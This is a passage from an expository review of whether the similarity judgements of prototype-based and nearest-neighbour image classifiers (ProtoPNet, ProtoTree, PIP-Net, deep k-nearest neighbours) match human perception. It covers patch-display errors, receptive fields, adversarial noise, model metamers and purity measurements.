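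Participants were more positive when the question was about content. Their average rating was 3.60 for whether the prototype represents a feature they could observe in the image, and 3.56 for whether the prototypes in a row represent a coherent idea. Someone can agree that both pictures contain a wheel and still think the wheels don't look much alike. If Davoodi and colleagues had asked about visual likeness rather than conceptual closeness, their acceptance rates might have been even lower.

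## Does the displayed image patch show what the network compared?

The workers who rejected most matches were judging regions that software had marked on photographs. If the software marks the wrong region, a match can look absurd even though the network compared two patches that look alike. Some of the gap between latent and perceptual similarity could therefore come from errors in marking, which better software would remove.

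### From a grid of scores to a rectangle

Each of the 49 scores in a ProtoPNet activation map stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Before drawing the rectangle, the software enlarges the grid of scores by cubic interpolation, which fills the space between them with smooth curves. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) warn that the smooth result leads non-experts to think the network has scored every pixel.

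The highest 5% of pixels cover about two and a half squares of the grid. If those squares are next to each other, the rectangle is small. If the two highest scores are at the left and right edges of the photograph, the rectangle stretches across the whole width and includes everything between them. Davoodi and colleagues show an example in which the heatmap is strongest over irrelevant background, but ProtoPNet's rectangle also includes foreground. A viewer would wrongly conclude that the network had matched part of the subject. In their own study, they outline the area with activation above 70%.

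The accuracy of an outline depends on the heatmap under it. Schlinge and colleagues point out that enlargement uses only the grid of scores and assumes that the backbone has kept the information from each region of the photograph in the corresponding square. ProtoPool and PIP-Net use the same enlargement method.

### What one vector can depend on

Whether that assumption holds depends on the receptive field, the region of the input whose pixels can influence a given latent vector. In a deep network, this region is much larger than a 32-pixel square.

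In VGG19, one of ProtoPNet's original backbones, each convolutional layer computes a value from a 3 by 3 block of the layer below. A value depends on 3 by 3 pixels after one layer and 5 by 5 after two. Every few layers the network also halves the width and height of its grid, so each later 3 by 3 block spans twice as many pixels. By the last layer the region is 268 pixels wide, which is wider than the photograph, so the vector at the centre of the grid can depend on every pixel. A corner vector can depend on only 150 by 150 pixels, or 45% of the photograph, because the rest of its region falls outside the picture. On average, each of the 49 vectors can depend on about 70% of the photograph.

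Carmichael and colleagues report that the lowest average among the networks evaluated in earlier papers is 70%, and that most average 100%. They conclude that existing part-prototype networks usually compare whole images, although the displays show small parts. They also object to treating position in the grid as position in the photograph. If a network swapped the rows and columns of its last grid, the software would still draw the top-right score at the top right, although it came from the bottom left. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, found that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses it.

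The receptive field is an upper limit on the region the network compared, though. It includes every pixel that could affect a vector, however slightly, and pixels near the middle usually affect it far more than those at the edge. A network whose receptive field covers the whole image may still base a match almost entirely on a bird's head.

### Shrinking the receptive field

Carmichael and colleagues built a network, PixPNet, that takes its patch vectors from an earlier layer of the backbone, where the receptive field is smaller. They chose the layers by training various backbones on a small subset of ImageNet and looking for good accuracy at each size of receptive field. They also replaced the enlargement step with software that calculates the exact receptive field of each vector and assigns the vector's score to that whole region, keeping the highest score where regions overlap.

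To compare the old and new heatmaps, they started from an image of random pixels and restored the real pixels one at a time, beginning with those the heatmap ranked highest. With a good heatmap, the prototype's score should return to its original value early. These are some of the results on uncropped CUB photographs:

| Backbone | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels needed, enlarged grid | Pixels needed, new heatmap |
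|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, earlier layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 84.1% | 13.0% |
| VGG16, earlier layer | 15.7% | 76.4% | 35.5% | 7.0% |
| VGG16, last layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 55.5% | 32.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69.9% | 80.1% | 39.6% | 13.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 69.8% | 76.6% | 97.8% | 72.8% |
| VGG19, last layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 92.9% | 43.4% |

The new heatmap needed fewer pixels with every backbone tested. The two ResNets have the same average receptive field, but one needed 13.0% of the pixels and the other needed 72.8%. Receptive field size is therefore a poor guide to how much of the photograph a score depends on in practice.

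Networks with small receptive fields are also less accurate. VGG13, whose receptive fields cover 9.7% of the image on average, is about five percentage points less accurate than VGG19, whose receptive fields cover 70.4%. A region that covers 70% of a photograph is hardly a part of a bird. The most accurate PixPNet, at 81.8%, has an average receptive field of 100%. Carmichael and colleagues still list it among the networks whose prototypes correspond to parts of images, which contradicts their criticism of other networks. Their accuracy figures are conservative, because they used a separate set of photographs to guide training after discovering that the published ProtoPNet code uses accuracy on the test photographs.

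### Blacking out the displayed pixels

To check the displays of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, Xu-Darme and colleagues blacked out the pixels that a display ranked as most important, up to 2% of the photograph (about 1,000 pixels). They then recorded how much of the similarity score remained at the same place in the grid. The score should drop sharply if the display is accurate.

They compared enlargement with two methods that trace a score back through the backbone to the pixels. SmoothGrads measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel and averages the result over ten noisy copies of the image. Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which Srishti Gautam and colleagues designed for ProtoPNet, divides the score among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the input.

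For patches in new bird photographs, blacking out the pixels that ProtoTree's display ranked highest left 95% of the score on average, compared with 98% for pixels chosen at random. Blacking out the pixels that PRP ranked highest left 65%. ProtoTree's software sets every score in the grid except the highest to zero before enlarging the grid, so its display depends entirely on the position of one square. The enlarged grid did better for ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, where 71% of the score remained, compared with 61% for PRP and 93% for random pixels. Xu-Darme and colleagues attribute the better result to their use of cropped photographs for ProtoPNet, in which the bird fills more of the picture and is harder to miss.

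They also counted how often a displayed patch misses the bird, which they defined as less than 5% of the patch overlapping the bird's outline:

| Network | Photographs | Prototypes that miss, enlarged grid | Prototypes that miss, PRP | New patches that miss, enlarged grid | New patches that miss, PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | Uncropped | 35.4% | 0.5% | 51.9% | 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | Cropped | 2.1% | 1.4% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
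| ProtoPNet, VGG19 | Cropped | 15.4% | 10.0% | 23.3% | 16.6% |

In one example, ProtoTree's display suggests that the network matched two tree branches, while the other methods show that it also used the bird. Half the evidence ProtoTree displayed for new photographs seemed to be background, but almost all of that was an effect of how the patches were drawn. A longer version of the paper, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), also reports the opposite error. Gautam's team had found cases where ProtoPNet's imprecise display hid a reliance on artefacts such as watermarks.

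The deletion test also estimates how much of the photograph matters in practice. Using PRP, Xu-Darme and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's prototypes with ResNet-50 lost 80% of their score after less than 2% of the photograph was blacked out. For ProtoTree's prototypes, and ProtoPNet's with VGG19, the same loss required blacking out about 7%. These areas are far smaller than the receptive fields, so the claim that the networks compare whole images looks too strong.

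However, some of the difference between ProtoPNet and ProtoTree may come from their score formulas. ProtoTree's score is e^(−d), where d is the squared distance. Starting from an exact match, ProtoTree's score falls by 80% when d reaches 1.61, while ProtoPNet's does so when d reaches only 0.19. The estimates also come from the prototypes' own source photographs, where ProtoPNet's score is most sensitive, so matches in new photographs may depend on a wider area.

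PRP is not reliably better than enlargement either. In Carmichael and colleagues' restoring test, PRP needed 25.4% of the pixels with ResNet-18, while enlargement needed 96.8%. With ResNet-50, PRP needed all of them, slightly more than enlargement. The two teams took vectors from different layers and ran opposite tests, which may explain why their results disagree.

### Changing pixels outside the rectangle

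If a rectangle contained everything the network compared, changes outside it would not affect the score. The benchmark of Sacha and colleagues, which adds crafted noise only there, tests this. It also measures a change of rank, which is how many more prototypes of other classes score higher than the altered one. These are the results on CUB for four networks with a ResNet-34 backbone:

| Network | Loss of score | Prototypes that overtake it | Shift of rectangle | Accuracy before and after noise |
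|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 13.5 | 24.0% | 76.4% to 68.2% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 12.7 | 27.7% | 82.5% to 70.4% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 4.5 | 31.8% | 80.8% to 76.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 2.9 | 16.0% | 81.6% to 75.8% |

For ProtoPNet, an average of 13.5 prototypes from other species overtook the one that had matched most strongly. If that is typical, the best match would drop out of the top ten even though nothing inside its rectangle had changed. ProtoTree's figures here also confirm the copying error in Janusz and colleagues' comparison.

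The test is harsher than ordinary use because the noise can change each pixel value by up to 0.4. Sacha and colleagues don't state the scale, but even if they applied the noise after the usual rescaling of colours, this limit is roughly three times the one Hoffmann and colleagues used. The test is also milder in one way, because the noise stays out of a larger area than a ProtoPNet user would see. Sacha and colleagues' rectangle surrounds the highest 10% of pixels, while ProtoPNet's own surrounds the highest 5%.

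The loss of score is also hard to compare between networks with different formulas. Sacha and colleagues retrained TesNet without its special training terms, and it remained just as stable. They suspect this is because its similarity function projects patch vectors onto prototypes instead of measuring a distance. ProtoQuant's score comes from a softmax, which compares a patch with all the stored vectors at once and can stay close to its maximum as long as one of them is clearly the nearest. Some of the stability of the transformer version's score may therefore come from the formula.

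Rank and accuracy are more informative. Janusz and colleagues report that an average of 0.23 prototypes overtook ProtoQuant's top match with a transformer backbone, and 0.34 with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional backbone. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, the top match's score fell by 6.8% and its rectangle shifted by 11.7%, but accuracy fell only from 87.9% to 86.2%. InfoDisent's top match lost almost none of its score, but an average of 13.66 prototypes overtook it, so the noise must have raised their scores.

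The receptive field seems to contribute to the problem. When Sacha and colleagues replaced ProtoPNet's ResNet-34 with VGG16, which has a narrower receptive field, the loss of score fell from 23.7% to 7.0%, and the average number of prototypes that overtook the top match fell from 13.5 to 1.2. However, accuracy with VGG16 was lower than with ResNet-34 even without the noise, and the noise still reduced it by about six points.

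### Training networks to use what they show

Sacha and colleagues also trained networks to depend less on the pixels outside the rectangle. During training, each image passes through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the strongly matched area blanked out, and the loss increases if the two activation maps differ. They also covered random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise.

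With both measures, ProtoPNet's score loss fell from 23.7% to 1.7% and its rectangle's shift fell from 24.0% to 8.5%, while accuracy on clean photographs stayed at 76.5%. Random covering alone cut the score loss to 5.0% and raised accuracy to 78.6%. It added almost no training time, whereas the second pass lengthened training by about 40%. The measures barely helped ProtoPool, whose rectangle still shifted by 30.0%.

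*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) goes further with a transformer-based classifier whose total for each class is an exact sum of contributions from parts and pairs of parts. Each part's contribution depends only on the patches credited to that part, which guarantees that the evidence comes from the displayed part. A person may still not see why the network found two wings alike.

### How much a better display could change

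For ProtoTree on uncropped photographs, a better display reduces the share of new patches that miss the bird from 51.9% to 0.5%, which could remove much of the apparent mismatch. This weakens HIVE's finding that ProtoTree's scores were almost unrelated to people's ratings, because participants saw the original rectangles and may often have rated the wrong pixels.

For ProtoPNet on cropped photographs, the possible gain looks smaller. PRP reduced the share of new patches that miss the bird by less than one percentage point with ResNet-50 and by about seven with VGG19. The true gain could be larger because this count includes only complete misses. If a network compared the heads and the display showed the wings, the patch would still count as on the bird. Neither Xu-Darme's team nor Carmichael's showed the competing displays to viewers, an experiment that would settle the matter.

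Davoodi and colleagues' study partly answers this question, because workers rejected most matches even when they were shown with outlines instead of rectangles. The outlines came from the same enlarged grids, so some may have been in the wrong place. But the same software outlined TesNet's prototypes, and workers' acceptance rate was 52 points higher for those than for its matches. Enlargement is less accurate for new photographs than for prototypes, but in Xu-Darme and colleagues' ProtoPNet figures the difference in complete misses is only seven or eight points, which is too small to explain the gap.

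A more accurate display could also make matches look worse. If the network matched the background but an imprecise rectangle covers a bird's wing, displaying the correct region would show the viewer that the match was poor.

Drawing errors cannot explain the drops in similarity score in the JPEG experiment or under Nauta and colleagues' hue shift, because the network computes the score before any software draws a patch. Xu-Darme and colleagues note that the hue test alters the whole photograph, so its result does not depend on where anyone thinks the patch is.

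The head-on-stomach experiment is more vulnerable to this objection. Its researchers identified the stomach by its position in the grid, but the vector at that position can also depend on pixels from the head. The network may therefore not have matched a head to a stomach in the way the picture suggests. Still, the highest score moved even though the researchers reported that the photograph looked unchanged.

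## Does the gap also appear when whole images are compared?

A classifier that retrieves whole training images shows the user complete photographs, so there is no patch to mark incorrectly. This removes one source of disagreement between latent and perceptual similarity. The other remains because the classifier still ranks the photographs by distances between vectors, and two images can have nearly identical vectors even when a person sees no resemblance between them.

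### Recounting the vote

Deep k-nearest neighbours, Papernot and McDaniel's method, classifies an image by the labels of its 75 nearest neighbours at each layer of a network. A four-layer network that reads house numbers would use 300 neighbours. If 270 of them show a 7, 20 show a 1 and ten show other digits, then 30 neighbours count against the label "7" and 280 count against "1".

The software compares these counts with the counts for 750 held-out images, each computed for the image's correct label. If 600 of the 750 have a count of 30 or more, the label "7" gets 600/750, or 0.8. If only three have a count of 280 or more, the label "1" gets 0.004. The classifier picks "7" and reports 0.8 as the credibility of its answer.

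Anyone with the list of labels could repeat this calculation on paper, but not the step that chose the 300 images. Nor could they tell from the photographs why one image ranked 75th and another 76th. The software ranks training images by comparing vectors, which in the early layers have tens of thousands of entries. To save time, it first sorts the vectors into groups, usually placing similar ones together, and then ranks only the candidates from the new image's groups. A close training image can therefore be left off the list if it was sorted into a different group.

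Simpler classifiers search once for neighbours in the latent space of a trained backbone and take an unweighted majority vote. The vote count is easier to check, but they find the neighbours with the same kind of calculation.

The credibility score also ignores distance, so an image far from everything in the training set would still get a high score if its 300 neighbours happened to share a label. This was not typical in Papernot and McDaniel's tests. When they gave pictures of letters to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average credibility was 6%, whereas the ordinary network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 33%. When they gave pictures of animals and objects to the house-number classifier, the averages were 15% and 52%. The neighbours of these unfamiliar images must usually have had mixed labels.

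### Guessing why two photographs are neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel tried the method on a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a ResNet trained on ImageNet labelled "basketball". Stock and Cissé had reported this mistake in a study of bias related to skin colour. Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten nearest training images of basketball, using the network's last hidden layer. Seven showed black players and three white players. In many of the ten, the ball was near the top of the picture and similar in colour to the football.

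The researchers suspected that the ball had influenced the label, so they cropped it from the photograph. The label changed to "racket", and the nearest images in that class all showed white tennis players on grass, dressed in white and with a hand in the air. They concluded that both the ball and skin colour had contributed to the first label.

The neighbours gave the researchers a possible cause to test, but didn't identify the actual cause. The basketball photographs shared several things with the original, including the ball, the white clothing, the position of the arms and, in most cases, the skin colour. A person looking at them can't tell how much each one contributed to the similarity. The crop is also an imperfect test, since it changed both the ball and the framing of the picture. Altering one property at a time, as Nauta and colleagues did with patches, would separate the possible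 causes better.

The display also makes the latent space look more orderly than it may be. Papernot and McDaniel searched only among training images of the predicted class, so all ten neighbours were certain to show basketball, even if images from other classes were closer. ProtoPNet's projection stage has the same restriction, so it can also leave out closer matches from other classes.

On simple pictures, the neighbours sometimes matched human judgement better than the recorded labels did. Papernot and McDaniel searched two sets of digit images for cases in which the classifier gave high credibility to a label other than the recorded one. In the examples they published, either the recorded label was wrong, as with a 4 labelled 9, or the digit was ambiguous. They don't report how many of the cases they found were plain mistakes by the classifier.

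### Noise and the depth of the comparison

Faint crafted noise can change an image's neighbours, just as it moved ProtoPNet's matches. Papernot and McDaniel used three standard methods to alter photographs of house numbers. The first two limited the change in any pixel to 0.05, about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file if the scale runs from 0 to 1. This table shows the share of images that each classifier labelled correctly:

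| Noise | Ordinary network | Deep k-nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| Calculated in one step | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Calculated in 20 smaller steps | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| Smallest change that flips the label | 4.7% | 80.5% |

Deep k-nearest neighbours did better because its vote includes the early layers, where the altered image's neighbours often still had the right label. The noise had more effect in later layers, where the neighbours increasingly came from the wrong class. Under the 20-step noise, the vote gave the wrong label for more than four in five images.

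Papernot and McDaniel then attacked the first layer directly, altering an image until its first-layer vector approached that of an image from a different class. With a limit of 0.1 per pixel, this fooled the classifier for 70.0% of the house numbers. In the published examples, however, the digit had become ambiguous or turned into the wrong digit. Bringing the first-layer vectors closer together apparently also made the images look more alike to people, though the researchers judged this themselves.

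Closeness in an early layer therefore seems to reflect appearance better than closeness in a late one, but it is less useful for classification. Two photographs of the same species in different poses have few pixels in common, and a network has to ignore such differences to classify them correctly. It may also ignore differences that matter to people.

### Model metamers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, measured this gap at successive stages of neural networks. In colour vision, metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same. A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces nearly the same values inside a network.

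To make one, the researchers ran a photograph through the network and recorded the values at one stage, which can be written as a long vector A. They started a second image from random noise, recorded its vector A′, and calculated the mismatch:

mismatch = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

The bars denote vector length, so a mismatch of 0 means the two vectors are identical. The software adjusted the pixels of the second image over 24,000 steps to minimize the mismatch, without changing the network. Each stage of these networks receives only the output of the previous stage, so images that match at one stage also match at every later stage.

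The researchers kept a metamer only if it passed two checks. On three different measures, its values had to match the photograph's more closely than those of a million randomly paired training images matched each other. The network also had to give the metamer and the photograph the same label.

The experiment started with 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories, such as bears, bottles and clocks. Participants on Mechanical Turk saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. No participant saw both a photograph and its metamer. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory test of the same task, people recognised 88.8% of unaltered photographs, and the online participants did at least as well.

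The first experiments covered ten networks trained on class labels, five of them on larger data sets than the others. People could recognise metamers from the early stages, which closely resembled the original photographs. Recognition fell at later stages and was close to guessing at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. Participants' wrong answers showed no reliable pattern, so people do not seem to have mistaken the metamers for other objects.

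Naming an image's category is an easier test than judging its likeness to another image, since a metamer of a robin could pass the test if it looked like any bird. An image that people can't place in the right category out of 16 has very little visible in common with the photograph, so these results are strong evidence that two images can be almost zero distance apart in latent space without looking alike. The brief display made the task harder, but it doesn't explain the result, because people recognised the photographs under the same conditions.

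If the stored images of a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares vectors at the same stage included such a metamer, it would probably rank at or near the top for the original photograph. The classifier would then show the user an image that looks like noise as its best evidence for "bear". Real collections contain photographs, though, and Feather and colleagues point out that networks and people often behave alike on natural images and differ on images unlike the training data. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often a retrieved photograph looks unrelated to the new one. To measure that, people would have to judge the retrieved photographs, as crowd workers judged ProtoPNet's patches.

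### Possible explanations for the metamers

Feather and colleagues found evidence against the possibility that the metamers looked like noise only because the software started from noise and stopped too soon. The final values usually correlated almost perfectly with the photograph's, and small differences in the quality of the match did not predict how recognisable a metamer was. Adding a penalty that favoured smooth images helped somewhat, but people still recognised the results less often than real photographs.

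Reliance on texture doesn't explain the result either. Two networks trained on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, had metamers that were just as hard to recognise.

In every variant the researchers tried, adversarial training produced metamers that people recognised significantly more often than those of the standard network, although late-stage metamers remained less recognisable than photographs. Training with random noise of the same size brought no such benefit. Surprisingly, among 25 adversarially trained networks, resistance to crafted noise was only weakly correlated with recognisability (0.31), and the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.099).

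Two modified versions of one small network resisted crafted noise equally well. One filters out fine detail before each step that shrinks its grid, and the other imitates the first visual area of the brain. The filtering network's metamers were much more recognisable when they came from its middle stages, but only slightly more so when they came from its last stages, which many nearest-neighbour classifiers would use.

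Other networks also failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard network. Across 219 stages of various networks, the metamers other networks recognised were largely the ones people recognised. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of what a network is insensitive to is specific to that network. A nearest-neighbour classifier could therefore return different neighbours for the same photograph if its backbone were changed, even if both versions were equally accurate.

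*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this conclusion with images optimised against several networks in turn. Metamers from the late layers of single networks were again unrecognisable. Groups of convolutional networks could produce natural-looking, recognisable metamers, but groups of ordinary transformers could not. Groups of adversarially trained transformers produced images that looked natural but scored low on recognisability, so a metamer can look natural without resembling its original.

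### What training on labels leaves out

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, attribute part of the problem to the labels. They call a network excessively invariant if its output stays the same when an image's content changes in a way that matters for the task.

To show this, they built a network that loses no information. It turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains, and it can compute the image back from the list. The classifier uses only 1,000 of these numbers, one for each ImageNet class. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of a VGG19.

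The researchers combined the 1,000 class scores of one image with the numbers that the classifier ignores from a second image, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. They could pair almost any visible content with any set of scores this way. Gradually adjusting an image produced the same kind of failure in a ResNet-152, an ordinary network that can't run backwards. The researchers judged the pictures by eye and did not test viewers.

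How far this applies to a case-based model depends on which numbers the model compares. A classifier that compared only the class scores would treat the two pictures as identical, while one that compared the full list would always find some difference between two different images. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and ProtoPNet usually compare vectors from just before the class scores. These vectors probably hold more visible detail than the scores but less than the full list. Even if a model kept all the detail, its distance measure could still give little weight to the differences people notice.

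The explanation from labels is that standard training penalises wrong labels, so if one feature already predicts the label, there is little reason for the class scores to reflect any others. A network that can tell species apart by a wing stripe does not need to represent beak shape, so it may place two birds with the same stripe and different beaks close together in latent space.

Jacobsen and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. In one version of the data, they added a single pixel whose position gave away the digit. In another, they placed each digit on a background texture that was typical of its class. They then removed the pixel or shuffled the textures in the test images. Every network had a training error below 0.6%, but the test errors were high:

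| Network and training | Error without the pixel | Error with shuffled textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, labels only | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network, labels only | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, extra training term | 34.73% | 59.99% |

The digits were fully visible during training, but the networks learned to rely on the added clue. The JPEG experiment on birds worked in much the same way, with compression artefacts as the clue.

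The extra training term adds a second classifier, which tries to read the label from the ignored numbers, and trains the main network to prevent this. Information about the class then has to move into the class scores. After this training, changing the ignored numbers altered only the style of a digit in pictures made by the same mixing procedure. For the invertible network alone, the term reduces errors by about 22 and 14 points, and an error rate of 60% is still very poor. The reduction of up to 38 points that Jacobsen and colleagues report compares the invertible network with the ResNet.

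Labels can't be the whole explanation, because Feather and colleagues also tested four networks trained without them, and people's recognition of these networks' metamers still approached guessing at the final stages. The networks learn to give similar vectors to different views of the same image, such as two crops, and this training rewards them for discarding details that differ between the views.

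Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied the training goal while keeping the architecture and data the same. Their eleven settings ranged from only predicting labels to only learning which images are probable, with mixtures in between. They compared the networks with people on six tests, including one in which people had chosen which of two distorted patches looked more like a reference patch. Agreement with people was never highest at either extreme and often peaked near an equal mixture.

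This fits the idea that training on labels alone discards detail that people use. But nine of the eleven settings are mixtures, so if the best setting on each test were random, it would be a mixture on all six tests about 30% of the time. The best settings cluster near the middle, which is better evidence than the fact that they are all mixtures.

However, Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained to resist small changes are more likely than ordinary ones to miss small changes that alter what an image shows. Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer for every image within a set distance of a training image. If some of those images show something else, the network learns to ignore a visible difference. Feather and colleagues started from noise, far from any photograph, so both findings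 may be true. Adversarial training could make late-stage metamers easier to recognise and also make a network miss small, meaningful changes.

### A zero that counts against "zero"

*Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025), subtitled "Can a 1 Look Like a 0?", tests whether a prototype's appearance agrees with its weight in the vote, which is a different question from whether latent similarity matches human perceptual similarity. The paper uses handwritten digits and a network whose prototypes are vectors for whole images. A decoder, a second network that turns vectors back into pictures, draws each prototype for the user.

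In the main experiment, the network used four prototypes to tell 0 from all other digits, and it labelled 99.83% of the test images correctly. The decoder drew one prototype as a clear 0, and the twelve test images closest to it were all 0s, so latent and perceptual similarity agreed. But when the researchers converted the final layer's two weights for this prototype into percentages, 66% went to "others" and 34% to "0".

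The 66:34 split means less than it seems to, because the final layer multiplies each prototype's squared distance by the weights, so an image exactly at the prototype gets nothing from it for either class. The split corresponds to a difference of about 0.66 between the weights. An image at a squared distance of 2 would therefore gain about 1.3 points for "0" relative to "others", and a more distant image would gain more. A user would expect the opposite from a picture of a 0. The prototype contributed least to the twelve closest images, which all received the correct label, and what little it added still favoured "0". The paper calls the prototype the decisive signal for "others", but it reports no test with the prototype removed.

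Users need to see the weights as well as the pictures. ProtoPNet is less prone to this problem because each of its prototypes starts with a positive weight for its own species and a negative weight for every other species.

In another experiment, the researchers fixed the prototypes at random values and trained the rest of the network around them. Accuracy was comparable, and the decoder still produced clear digits. Training had apparently arranged the images around the random vectors. This result doesn't settle what Baniecki and Biecek's experiment with car prototypes left open, because they kept an already trained backbone and retrained only the last layer.

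### Recent encoders

Some recent encoders, the networks that supply vectors for comparison, come close to human judgement on particular tasks, but none is closest on all of them. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compares 45 models, 15 of them encoders, with published human data on four tasks. Two of these test latent similarity directly, because the encoder picks the odd one out of three items by finding the pair with the highest cosine similarity. DINOv2 agreed with people best of the encoders on the colours of chart marks but was mid-ranked on photographs of objects, where CLIP was best. CLIP was unremarkable on colours. Accuracy was a poor guide to agreement. On silhouettes, 34 of the 45 models named more objects correctly than people did, but only four were as consistent with people as people are with each other in which images they got wrong, and all four were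 commercial models that answer in text. On textures, *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) reports a correlation with people of 0.96 for both CLIP and DINOv2, compared with 0.66 for the much older VGG-19. But the p-values imply only six data points per model, and the 95% interval around 0.66 runs from about −0.33 to 0.96, so the difference is uncertain.

### People working with retrieved images

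A retrieved photograph may help people even if they can't see why the network chose it. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) presents two classifiers that label a new image by matching its patches with corresponding patches of training images. Users see which patches the classifier matched, whereas a plain nearest-neighbour explanation shows only the retrieved images.

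The classifiers were 1 to 2 percentage points less accurate than a ResNet-50 and a nearest-neighbour classifier on ordinary test images, but 1 to 4 points more accurate on images unlike the training data. In a large study with ImageNet and CUB photographs, participants found the paired patches more useful than plain neighbours. The pairs also helped them reject the classifier's wrong answers more accurately than any other explanation in the study did. On both data sets, people and classifier together could be more accurate than either alone.

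The advantage over plain neighbours makes sense given the basketball example. A viewer shown ten photographs of players has to guess what they have in common with the new image. A line from one ball to another marks a specific proposed match, which the viewer can reject if the two things don't correspond.

Better decisions don't show that people saw the similarity the network had calculated, though. Someone who is unsure about a bird can compare it with the retrieved photograph in their own way, notice that a wing bar is missing, and reject the label. The photograph would help in this way whatever features the network had used to rank it first. Researchers could test this by replacing the retrieved images with random training images of the same predicted class. If participants did equally well with the random images, the help would come from seeing examples of the class rather than from the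 network's ranking.

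## Can a model's similarity be brought closer to human perception?

Adversarial training and random compression make matches harder to disturb, but neither trains a network to reproduce human judgements of similarity. Researchers have since tried to do this by changing how a network learns its prototypes, handling colour separately, letting users edit prototypes, and retrieving whole images that score well on automatic similarity measures. Few of these researchers asked people whether the new matches look more alike.

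### Training patches to agree across altered views

PIP-Net, a part-prototype network from 2023, is based on Nauta's team's hypothesis that the gap between model and human similarity arises mainly because earlier networks encourage interpretable prototypes only at the level of classes. ProtoPNet's cluster term treats all images of a class as if they contained the same parts. When the images don't, the network can lower the term by giving unlike parts similar vectors, as with the sun and the dog.

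PIP-Net therefore learns which patches are alike before it learns any labels. For the first ten passes over the data, the software makes two altered copies of each image. The engineers choose alterations that leave the copies looking similar to a person, which is how human perception enters the training. The network is trained to assign each patch in one copy to the same prototype as the corresponding patch in the other.

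PIP-Net doesn't measure distances to stored vectors. Each entry in a patch's vector stands for one prototype, and the entries add up to 1, so an entry of 0.9 means that the patch almost certainly belongs to that prototype. For two views of a patch, with vectors z′ and z″, the alignment loss is:

loss = −log(z′ · z″)

The dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. In a network with only two prototypes, the loss is 0.20 if both views give (0.9, 0.1), and 1.71 if the second view gives (0.1, 0.9) instead. If both views give (0.5, 0.5), they agree perfectly but the loss is still 0.69, so minimizing it also requires assigning each patch to a single prototype.

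A network could satisfy the first term by assigning every patch of every image to one prototype, so a second term penalises it unless every prototype appears in each batch of images. Both terms stay in place for the next 60 passes, while the network also learns the labels. Its final layer adds up the prototypes it found, each multiplied by a non-negative weight, and training pushes most of the weights to zero. On CUB this left about 495 prototypes, compared with ProtoPNet's 2,000, and an explanation shows about four for the predicted species.

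PIP-Net loses little accuracy compared with similar networks. With a ConvNeXt backbone, it labelled 84.3% of the CUB test photographs correctly, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet and 85.5% for ProtoPool, which both used older backbones. The loss is larger compared with an ordinary network. On 158 classes of everyday images, PIP-Net reached 85% accuracy and a plain ConvNeXt 91%, although the team had not tuned PIP-Net for this data set.

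The network learns to ignore only the differences that the alterations introduce. In a later test on birds, *LucidPPN* reports that randomly rotating the hues of the photographs cut PIP-Net's accuracy from 83.9% to 53.0%, so the alterations had not made the network insensitive to hue. It is debatable whether they should have, since people also use colour to tell birds apart.

### Purity

To check that each prototype sticks to one thing, Nauta's team measured its purity. The CUB photographs come with points marking the centres of 15 body parts. For each prototype, the software takes the ten patches with the highest scores, treats each as a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and counts how many contain the centre of the same part. If nine of the ten contain the crown of the head, the purity is 0.9. These are the averages on training photographs:

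| Network | Backbone | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 0.13 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet | 0.35 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 0.44 |
| PIP-Net, before learning labels | ResNet | 0.29 |
| PIP-Net, fully trained | ResNet | 0.63 |
| PIP-Net, before learning labels | ConvNeXt | 0.61 |
| PIP-Net, fully trained | ConvNeXt | 0.92 |

The gap between 0.92 and 0.44 reflects a change of backbone as well as method, because the older networks all used a ResNet. With the same type of backbone, PIP-Net scores 0.63, still a clear improvement on 0.44.

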